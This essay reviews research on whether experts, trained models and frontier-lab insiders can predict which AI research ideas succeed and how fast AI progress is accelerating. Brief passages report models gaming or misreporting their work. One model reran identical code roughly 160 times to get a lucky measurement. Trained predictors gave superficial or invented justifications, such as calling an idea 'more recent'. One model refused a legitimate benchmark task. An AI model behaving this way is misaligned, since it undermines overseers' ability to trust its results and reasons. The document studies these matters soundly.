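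For the human test, Wen and colleagues picked 45 difficult pairs from natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. They recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics. The researchers had written 18.6 papers on average, and 68 per cent had published on the topic they judged. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair, and the majority view in each group of five counted as its answer. Wen and colleagues compared the groups' answers with those of a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that they had trained on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and given a search tool for older papers.

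| Who predicted | Right answers out of 45 | Score (per cent) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five researchers | 22 | 48.9 | 35 to 63 |
| Best researcher on each topic, chosen afterwards | 27 | 60.0 | 45 to 73 |
| Trained GPT-4.1 with paper search | 29 | 64.4 | 50 to 77 |

The researchers' majority vote did no better than chance. The software's lead of seven pairs is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two intervals overlap widely. If the researchers and the software were equally good and made their mistakes independently, one of them would finish at least seven pairs ahead about one time in six. But Wen and colleagues marked the software more strictly than the researchers. They showed it each pair twice, reversing the order of the ideas, and counted it wrong unless it chose the winner both times.

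The score of 60.0 per cent doesn't show that any of the researchers had skill. Wen and colleagues chose the best person on each topic using the same answers they then scored. If five people each guessed at random on nine pairs, the average number per topic, the best of them would typically get about 69 per cent right.

The researchers also agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance. On average, 75.1 per cent of them sided with the majority, compared with the 69 per cent expected if five people each decided by coin toss. Pooling opinions helps when each person is right more often than not, but these researchers showed little sign of that.

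This experiment is only weak evidence about frontier labs. Wen and colleagues recruited people who knew the topics, not people who worked at such labs, and the participants read short summaries of strangers' ideas. A lab researcher judging a colleague's proposal may know the code, the data and any recent failures. The pairs were also unusually hard. The same software scored 77 per cent on the full set of 1,585 pairs, so the participants might have done better on that set too.

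### Ratings before and after the work

Experts also struggle to rate full research proposals. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to each carry out a different idea that experts had already rated. Human researchers had thought of 19 of the ideas, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. Each project took 103 hours on average. New reviewers then rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

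Before seeing results, reviewers expected the AI's ideas to be more effective than the researchers' own, rating them 6.0 out of 10 on average against 4.8. Once results were in, the AI's average fell to 4.1. The researchers' average stayed at 4.8, but the ranking of their individual ideas changed. The correlation between early and late effectiveness scores was 0.02 for the researchers' ideas and 0.17 for the AI's, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none.

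Nineteen ideas are too few to rule out moderate skill, since a true correlation as high as 0.47 would fit the data. The early and late ratings also came from different people, and disagreement between reviewers pushes any correlation towards zero. Some reviewers hardly tried to predict the result. One wrote "This is pretty hard to predict" and then judged what the paper would be worth if the experiments succeeded. A forecaster who hears that an idea is exciting should therefore ask separately how likely it is to work.

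### Judging small training runs

Machine-learning researchers did better at predicting the results of training small networks. Each question in *ArchitectureIQ*, a test by Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026), describes an invented dataset and three ways to train a network on it, and participants choose the one they think will give the best result. Ten researchers answered 50 questions each. They averaged 51.0 per cent, well above the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing, and the best scored 66.0 per cent. They probably had more relevant practice than the participants in Wen's experiment, because anyone who trains networks has seen many runs succeed or fail.

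Leading language models scored about 76 per cent on the full set of 500 questions. They got 85 to 87 per cent right when the options differed only in the training algorithm and its settings, but 58 to 61 per cent when only the design of the network varied. The best human score on design questions was 65 per cent, though that is about 11 out of 17. The models' answers also depended too little on the data. When Ren and colleagues changed only the dataset, and this changed which option won, accuracy fell to between 46 and 50 per cent.

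### Experts who choose their own experiments

Researchers in a lab choose a series of experiments and learn from each one, and a quiz can't measure how well they do this. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill in 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The experts worked on eight tasks, such as selecting training data, with 40 hours on one processor for each. They decided what to try, and an AI agent wrote and ran the code. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human standard.

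Language models did the same tasks with the same coding agent. The best expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same scores, so the model would need about 17 hours of computing where the expert needed 40. This estimate comes from only seven tasks, because the model refused one, and the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37.

The experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. This part of good judgment is relational knowledge in Collins's sense, because an expert can explain it in one sentence and a beginner could adopt it the same day.

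The tasks gave quick, reliable scores, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's advantage over the expert standard fell from 1.12 to 0.54. No experts attempted these versions, so nobody knows whether they would have coped better.

Researchers might also predict the results of their own experiments better than an outsider could, because they know things that are not in the written plan. Nobody seems to have tested this in people at a frontier lab. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested it with AI agents, which read a recent paper, designed 415 small experiments and gave each a probability of meeting a target they had set. Forecasts were scored by the average squared gap between the probability and the result, so lower is better and a constant forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25. The agents scored 0.192. A fresh copy of the same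 model did about as well from the paper and the written plans alone, so the agents gained no measurable advantage from having searched the literature and thought through the design. The plans had to be complete enough for another agent to carry out, so the designers may have known little that was not in them.

Good judgment can also mean anticipating what other researchers will work on next. *IdeaTaste* (2026) measures this by comparing models' proposals with later papers. In this benchmark, a close match counts as agreement with the research community, not as a sign of quality, so a researcher could score well just by knowing what her colleagues like.

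### Learning from results without explanations

Wen and colleagues also compared two ways of training GPT-4.1 to make predictions. This comparison is more relevant to tacit knowledge than the contest with the researchers. When they gave the model pairs of ideas and told it only which had won, its score on the full test set rose from 51.4 to 77.0 per cent. It scored about 48 per cent when they instead trained it to write out an argument before answering.

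The experiment shows that bare results can teach a model to predict, and that a weak predictor's explanations make poor teaching material. GPT-4.1 wrote the arguments itself, at a stage when it could hardly do the task. Wen and colleagues discarded arguments that ended in the wrong answer, but with only two possible answers, a bad argument will reach the right one about half the time. Their 25 human participants had also written down reasons for their choices, but the training did not use them, so the experiment leaves open whether this kind of judgment can be put into words.

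In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) repeated the comparison with a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. Like Wen and colleagues, they asked about each pair in both orders and required the right answer both times. A model that guesses at random each time scores 25 per cent (0.5 × 0.5), and one that always picks whichever idea comes first scores zero. A model that chooses an idea at random but sticks to it in both orders scores 50 per cent.

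| Training | Score (per cent) | Reasons the model gave |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | Not assessed |
| Results only | 77.1 | None |
| Imitating reasons from papers | 37.5 | Not assessed |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 72.7 | None, or a few repeated sentences |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 71.4 | Coherent |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning (Dr. GRPO) | 71.4 | Superficial |

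Imitation may have failed partly because there were few explanations to learn from. Mule and colleagues found only 170 pairs of methods for which a paper explained why one did better, compared with about 10,600 pairs with a result. But when they used 1,369 pairs with explanations written by GPT-5, all of which reached the right answer, the model still scored only 25.5 per cent, no better than guessing.

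Reinforcement learning rewarded the model mainly for choosing the winner and slightly for using the right format. One version soon stopped giving reasons. When Mule and colleagues penalised short answers, it repeated three or four sentences before choosing. Another version justified choices by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. The version with coherent reasons got about 12 fewer of the 869 test pairs right than the one with empty reasons. A reader would find its answers more convincing but would have no reason, based on the scores, to trust them more. Nobody has shown that the stated reasons determined its choices.

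All the trained models did worse outside language processing. On 705 pairs from fields such as speech synthesis and chemistry, the versions in the last three rows of the table scored between 46 and 49 per cent, and the one trained only on results scored 46. Some of this drop came from the pairs themselves, since GPT-5, which had no special training for either set, also fell from 61 to 46 per cent. On Wen's test pairs, which cover several areas of AI, the best of Mule's models scored 67.5 per cent.

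### What written knowledge can add

Written advice helps when someone has checked it against results. Ren and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 answer new questions about training and state the principles it relied on, such as how to compare learning rates. They scored each principle by whether the answers that used it were right. After eight rounds, they gave the 20 best principles to GPT-4o, an older model, and its score rose from 53.2 to 67.6 per cent. Claude Opus 5 gained little, presumably because it already used most of them. Part of this skill can therefore be written down, even though more reasoning time hardly improved any model's answers.

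Records of past experiments help even more. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, had Claude Opus 5 predict how much each proposed change would improve a system, then compared its ranking with the actual one. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match exactly, averaged 0.51 across five projects without records and 0.77 when the model could read the results of earlier experiments in the same project. On one of these projects, increasing the model's reasoning effort from low to maximum raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at low effort raised it to 0.89.

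The records were ordinary descriptions of changes and their measured effects, and a lab could share them in a file. Much of what looks like an insider's intuition may likewise come from seeing results that outsiders haven't seen.

Records from other projects helped less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate comparison, and a simple rule for using them could mislead. Variants of a training algorithm called Muon had mostly helped in other projects, so a program that looked for similar past experiments predicted that a Muon variant would help Nanochat, a small language model. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant increased its prediction error by 0.036 bits per byte. Claude, without any records, had predicted an increase of 0.035.

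### Whether an accurate predictor has tacit knowledge

Wen's trained model can pick winners without giving reasons, much as a skilled researcher might. Whether this counts as tacit knowledge depends on what goes on inside it. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, takes up an account by the philosopher Martin Davies, who called a rule tacitly known when a system doesn't state it but has an internal structure that makes it behave accordingly. Davies set three conditions:

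- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs mean something.
- Causal systematicity: cases with a common meaning pass through a common internal mechanism.
- Syntactic structure: the inputs for those cases share a property that sets the mechanism off.

Davies thought that neural networks would fail the last condition, because a network represents the same word differently in different contexts. Budding argues that it's enough for a language model to represent similar inputs in similar ways, and that current models do so.

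The main test is to change something inside the system and see what else changes. In an experiment that Budding discusses, researchers altered a language model's parameters so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then also wrote that someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. If it had only memorised separate sentences, the edit would have changed just one answer. Budding considers this promising but preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, and leaves aside whether it is knowledge in any stronger sense.

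Nobody has reported such a test on a model that compares research ideas. Suppose Wen's model had learned that methods that retrain a network usually beat methods that only reword the prompt. On Davies's account, one mechanism would have to drive all those choices, and disabling it would have to affect all of them. Wen and colleagues instead examined the model's choices to see whether it relied on shortcuts. Its accuracy was similar whether the newer or the older idea had won, and it held up when they attached a famous lab's name to the losing idea. Mule and colleagues reworded the winning ideas and found little change. These checks make it less likely that the models respond only to style or reputation, but they can't show whether a common mechanism drives the choices.

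Collins, who holds that only people know things, would probably call such a model a partial mechanisation of research judgment.

### Relying on predictions without reasons

A forecaster can rely on an unexplained prediction if the predictor has a good record on similar cases. Mule's strict scoring understates how useful the model's answers are when they don't depend on the order in which the ideas are presented. The trained models chose the same idea in both orders for more than 85 per cent of pairs, so when the one trained on results did so, it was right between 77 and 91 per cent of the time. A forecaster could ignore its answers for pairs where its choice changed with the order.

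It is harder to know when such a record stops applying. Wen and colleagues tried their model on 33 unpublished comparisons, drawn from the same project that supplied Si's 43 ideas. It got 21 right, or 64 per cent, but its true accuracy could be anywhere from 47 to 78 per cent, so it may be no better than chance. A sound explanation of why a method works would help. GRPO's formula, for example, gives an engineer reason to expect that dynamic sampling will help on a new task. A forecaster with only a record has to wait for results from the new task to learn whether it still applies, and by then he may no longer need the prediction.

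These predictors also pick only the better of two methods, while forecasters usually want to know how much better it will be, or how soon a model will reach some ability. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments and divided each error by the usual change from one experiment to the next. Predicting that each score would match the previous one gave an average error of 0.61. Random variation between runs makes an error of at least 0.21 unavoidable, and models have closed about half of the gap between 0.61 and 0.21.

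Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, also found that language models were unreliable at forecasting scores, so they had a model rank proposals instead. At each step, an AI research agent wrote 15 candidate programs and the model chose one to run. With the model's help, the agent took about 15 hours to reach the performance it otherwise reached in 24, a 1.6-fold speedup. Each task used a single processor, and the gain might be smaller in a frontier lab whose researchers already choose well. If a lab measured a similar gain on its own large experiments, a forecaster could use that number to raise their estimate of the lab's pace without knowing why the model preferred any particular experiment.

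## Do lab insiders forecast AI progress better than outsiders?

A forecaster who can't tell how fast AI will improve could adopt the predictions of people who work at frontier labs. Their advantages over him are knowledge of unpublished facts, judgment trained on many experiments, and a feel for what their lab will do next.

Unpublished facts usually go out of date within months, once the lab releases the model or rivals match it. Failed experiments may be an exception because labs rarely announce them. Someone who knows that a promising method failed at large scale may stay better informed than outsiders for years.

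An insider's judgment stays useful as long as the work resembles the work she learned from, which could be several years. But her sense of the lab's plans covers only the next model or two, and it gradually goes out of date once she leaves.

### When intuition deserves trust

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when others should trust a professional's intuition. Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgment, while Klein had studied people such as firefighters who make good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree on many issues but agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular, so that what the expert can see now has a stable connection to what happens later. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those connections through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

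A regular environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players often lose hands, but the odds don't change from night to night. Kahneman and Klein also concluded that people's confidence in a judgment is a poor guide to whether it is correct. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus among researchers since the 1990s that expert judgment develops only under conditions that can be specified.

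The conditions hold to very different degrees for three things a lab employee might predict. The counts below assume she sees the results of two experiments a week and that her lab trains a major new model every six months.

| Prediction | Is the environment regular? | Wait for the result | Results seen in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week-long experiment | Mostly, while the recipe stays similar | Days | About 500 |
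| The next model generation | Partly, since formulas predict the loss better than they predict abilities | Months | About 10 |
| The next ten years of AI | Doubtful, since money, chips, laws and new inventions all matter | Ten years | None |

The number of results also limits how well anyone can check her skill. Suppose she is right about 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions. After ten results, this would be hard to tell from luck, because someone tossing a coin would get at least seven right 17 per cent of the time. After 100 results, a coin-tosser would get at least 70 right only about once in 25,000 tries. A lab could therefore establish her skill at judging experiments within a year, but her skill at predicting model releases would still be in doubt after five years.

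Practice doesn't guarantee skill even when results come quickly, as Wen's 25 researchers showed by voting no more accurately than chance. Insiders can break a ten-year forecast into parts that change more regularly, such as the falling price of computing, but outsiders can extrapolate most of those trends equally well.

### How AI experts compared with superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in AI or another field, and some were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on many subjects. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, including four on AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

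| Outcome | Domain experts (per cent) | Superforecasters (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4 | 9.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25.0 | 7.2 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5 | 20.1 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6 | 2.3 |
| Average | 24.6 | 9.7 |

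AI progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. If the four questions were independent, the combined outcome would be about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But the questions were far from independent. Language models improved faster than either group expected, which raised all four results together, so the comparison is closer to one observation than to four.

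Forecasts about climate technology give a reason to doubt that the experts had special insight. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Both groups' forecasts of carbon capture from the air were at least 30 times too high, and the experts' forecast was nearly twice the superforecasters'. Experts seem to expect fast progress in their own field, which helped their forecasts in AI but hurt them in hydrogen.

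Across all resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters from either group failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so asking several insiders would work better than looking for the best one. People's accuracy on the short-term questions had no clear relation to their views on long-term risks, so it couldn't be used to decide whose view of 2100 to trust.

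The tournament's experts did not all work at frontier labs, so its results are only indirect evidence about insiders. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and others, alongside superforecasters. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes one round, which asked how AI would affect AI research. The panel is due to continue until 2028, and if enough lab staff take part, it could provide the scored record that nobody has yet published.

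### Amodei's prediction about code

Without such a record, most evidence about insiders comes from dated public statements. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of all code in three to six months. After the six months had passed, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, how the prediction had turned out. Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI generated about 40 per cent of all code and 20 to 25 per cent of the code that companies put into use. A chatbot's summary of surveys is a rough measure, but both estimates are far below 90 per cent.

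The prediction did come true inside Anthropic, though the company's published figures don't show exactly when. Ghosh (2026), in *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*, reported in June that Claude was producing more than 80 per cent of the new code merged into the company's software. According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's November update to its filing for a stock market listing puts Claude's share of code contributions in September at over 90 per cent. September 2026 was a year after Amodei's final deadline, and the figure covers only one company.

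Amodei had an unusually good view of how quickly models were learning to program. But a prediction about all code also depended on how quickly banks and hospitals would change the way they write software, and he had no special insight into that. One famous prediction is also weak evidence of his general accuracy. A fair record would include every dated forecast he made.

The same filing contains a newer prediction that nobody can score yet. Anthropic wrote that it could "imminently" reach its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, but gave no date. It based this on internal estimates and its expectations of future models. The company also warned that it measures the pace of progress with a delay, so it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it had happened.

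### How developers misjudged their own speed

People can also be wrong about what is happening in their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that tested this, run by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR recruited 16 programmers, who listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. The programmers estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use.

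For work that would take 100 minutes without AI, these were the expected and actual times with it:

| Estimate | Minutes |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, in advance | 61 |
| 54 machine-learning experts, in advance | 62 |
| The programmers, in advance | 76 |
| The programmers, afterwards | 80 |
| Actual time | 119 |

The true figure could be between 102 and 139 minutes, but even 102 minutes contradicts every forecast. The machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at frontier labs, did no better than the economists. All the outside forecasters could earn money for accuracy, and one of the researchers said in a comment reproduced on Willison's weblog that the forecasters had known how much experience the programmers had with AI tools.

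The programmers were much better at estimating how long each task would take than how much time AI saved. Their time estimates had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. Kahneman and Klein's conditions explain the difference well. A programmer learns how long a job took every time she finishes one, but she never does the same job both with and without AI, so she gets no feedback on how much time AI saves.

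Screen recordings showed that when the programmers had AI, they spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting and checking results. Some said the work took less effort, which they could easily have mistaken for speed. They also complained that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects.

That trial tested tools from early 2025. METR (2026) began a follow-up that August with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. AI now appeared to cut the returning programmers' time by 18 per cent, though the true effect could have been anything from a 38 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase. For the new programmers, the estimated cut was 4 per cent, with a range from a 15 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase.

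METR calls these figures very weak evidence because the people who expected most from AI tended to stay out of the trial. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some participants struggled to record their time because they did other work while an AI agent was running. The true gain was probably larger than the trial measured.

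The programmers may have been better at predicting where AI would help than how much. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) re-analysed the data and estimated a gain of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on tasks where the programmers had predicted a large gain.

### Staff surveys in system cards

Labs use self-reports of this kind to help decide whether a model is dangerous. They usually release a model with a system card, a document describing its abilities and risks. Anthropic included a staff survey as early as its card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The company wants to know whether a model can replace its researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

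In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic staff who used the model heavily reported a median productivity gain of 2x and a mean above 3x. Hjalmar Wijk, quoted in a post by wunan, suspected that these numbers were inflated. Programmers in METR's trial thought their tasks had taken 80 minutes when they had taken 119, about 1.5 times as long. If Anthropic's staff misjudged their time by the same factor, a reported doubling of speed would really be a gain of about a third. This is only an illustration, because they were using much better tools than the programmers in the trial.

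METR (2026) criticised the survey in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. It objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed, based partly on its own tests of the model, that the risk was very low, but thought the report had not shown this.

For its April 2026 card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people. One said the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50 per cent chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. If the 18 were a random sample of the research staff, between 9 and 45 per cent of all research staff would probably agree with those four. When Anthropic discussed the question with respondents for the previous model, the numbers fell. It suspected that discussion would lower them again, but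 did not hold one this time. Questioning only the surprising answers would bias a survey towards what its organisers already believe.

Anthropic later published a longer survey about the same model. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, most respondents didn't expect it to be a full replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. They thought it would probably manage well-defined week-long tasks by then, and gave it almost even odds on vaguer ones. A lab could score short, dated predictions like these, and publishing the results would help outsiders decide how much to trust the next survey.

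Anthropic considered the survey but based its decision mainly on a "qualitative judgment" by the officer responsible for its safety policy, who had talked to staff and watched research being done. Its automated research tests could no longer rule anything out, because the model had already passed the highest human standard on all of them. Anthropic admits in the model's card that the basis of the officer's judgment is hard to make clear to others. It was thus asking the public to rely on something close to tacit knowledge, though it gave examples that readers could assess. In one, the model ran about 160 further experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to try to get a lucky measurement.

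### Outsiders who saw the lab's evidence

Six months later, outsiders with access to much of the same material made a similar judgment. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

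METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If that means 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. METR also thought that other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025. This fits Anthropic's claim in April that its latest gains came mainly from something other than AI-accelerated research, so the officer's hard-to-explain judgment holds up reasonably well.

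Anthropic's own estimate of how much AI was speeding up research was close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the speedup could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. The private version expressed more doubt, and an outsider who read only the public sentence would not have known how close the company was to its own threshold.

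The main disagreement was about whether Anthropic had crossed that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed it. When Anthropic decided that its newest model had not, Mowshowitz objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR also reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that even Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain how to put it together.

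People can also disagree about what a public fact implies. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Kwa (2026), who works at METR, inferred that Anthropic's researchers must be more than twice as productive, but some of his colleagues disagreed.

### Whether to defer to insiders

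Insiders deserve the most trust on what their lab's models can already do. Outsiders learned of Anthropic's acceleration largely because the company let METR see its records. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the resulting report persuaded many people to expect faster progress. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reports that Anthropic, when it published its 26 per cent estimate, called for the public to know as much as possible of what the labs know. The tournament also suggests that people who know AI well were less likely to dismiss rapid progress.

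Insiders are not a random sample, which is one reason to be cautious about their forecasts. Someone who expects AI to transform the world within a few years has more reason to join a frontier lab and to stay there. If 90 per cent of a lab's staff expect very fast progress, many of them may have expected it before they saw any of the lab's results. Their agreement is then much weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who initially disagreed.

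Insiders also have money and reputation at stake, which can push their forecasts up or down. A company raising funds gains from sounding close to a breakthrough, but it may prefer a modest estimate when a higher one would trigger costly safety measures under its own policy. Statements in a share filing are somewhat more reliable than interviews, because false ones can lead to lawsuits. But lawyers also fill the risk section with things that may never happen, to protect the company if they do.

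Employees who see progress speed up at their own lab could also easily overestimate how fast the whole field is moving. METR's estimate of 1.9 times came from Anthropic's models alone. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other labs. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

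In experiments, people give more weight to information when they believe it is secret, so inside information can look better than it is. The best-known comparison of insiders and outsiders comes from American intelligence, where superforecasters supposedly beat analysts with access to classified material by 30 per cent. But the analysts' forecasts came from an internal prediction market that may not have reflected their best judgment, and the two groups combined individual forecasts in different ways. The comparison still gives a forecaster reason to ask for an insider's record before deferring to her, but these flaws mean it doesn't show that secret information is useless.

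How much weight a forecaster should give an insider's prediction depends mostly on how far ahead she is predicting. If she says that a model already running in her lab can finish a certain kind of project, he should usually believe her over an outsider's extrapolation. But he should treat her prediction about AI in 2036 as one informed opinion among several, because her private facts will be long out of date by then and she has had no feedback on forecasts of that length.

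### Separating skill from private facts

No study has measured how much an insider's tacit skill adds to a forecast once outsiders have the same facts. Amodei had both private facts and long experience, so we can't tell from his record which of them helped or misled him. The tournament's AI experts differed from the superforecasters in training, outlook and probably acquaintances. METR's visit to Anthropic came closest to such a test, because outsiders saw many of the lab's facts and reached much the same estimate. But METR's staff are themselves experienced at measuring AI, they learned from the employees they interviewed, and nobody gave both sides the same questions and scored their answers.

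A lab could run a better test without publishing any secrets. It could give its own researchers and a group of equally experienced outsiders the same confidential records, then ask both groups to predict the results of the lab's next 100 experiments. A third group would make the same predictions from public information alone. Suppose the average squared error were 0.22 for the group without the records, 0.17 for the outsiders with them and 0.15 for the lab's staff. The records would then account for 0.05 of the staff's advantage of 0.07. Skill could account for at most the remaining 0.02, because the staff would also remember things nobody had written down.
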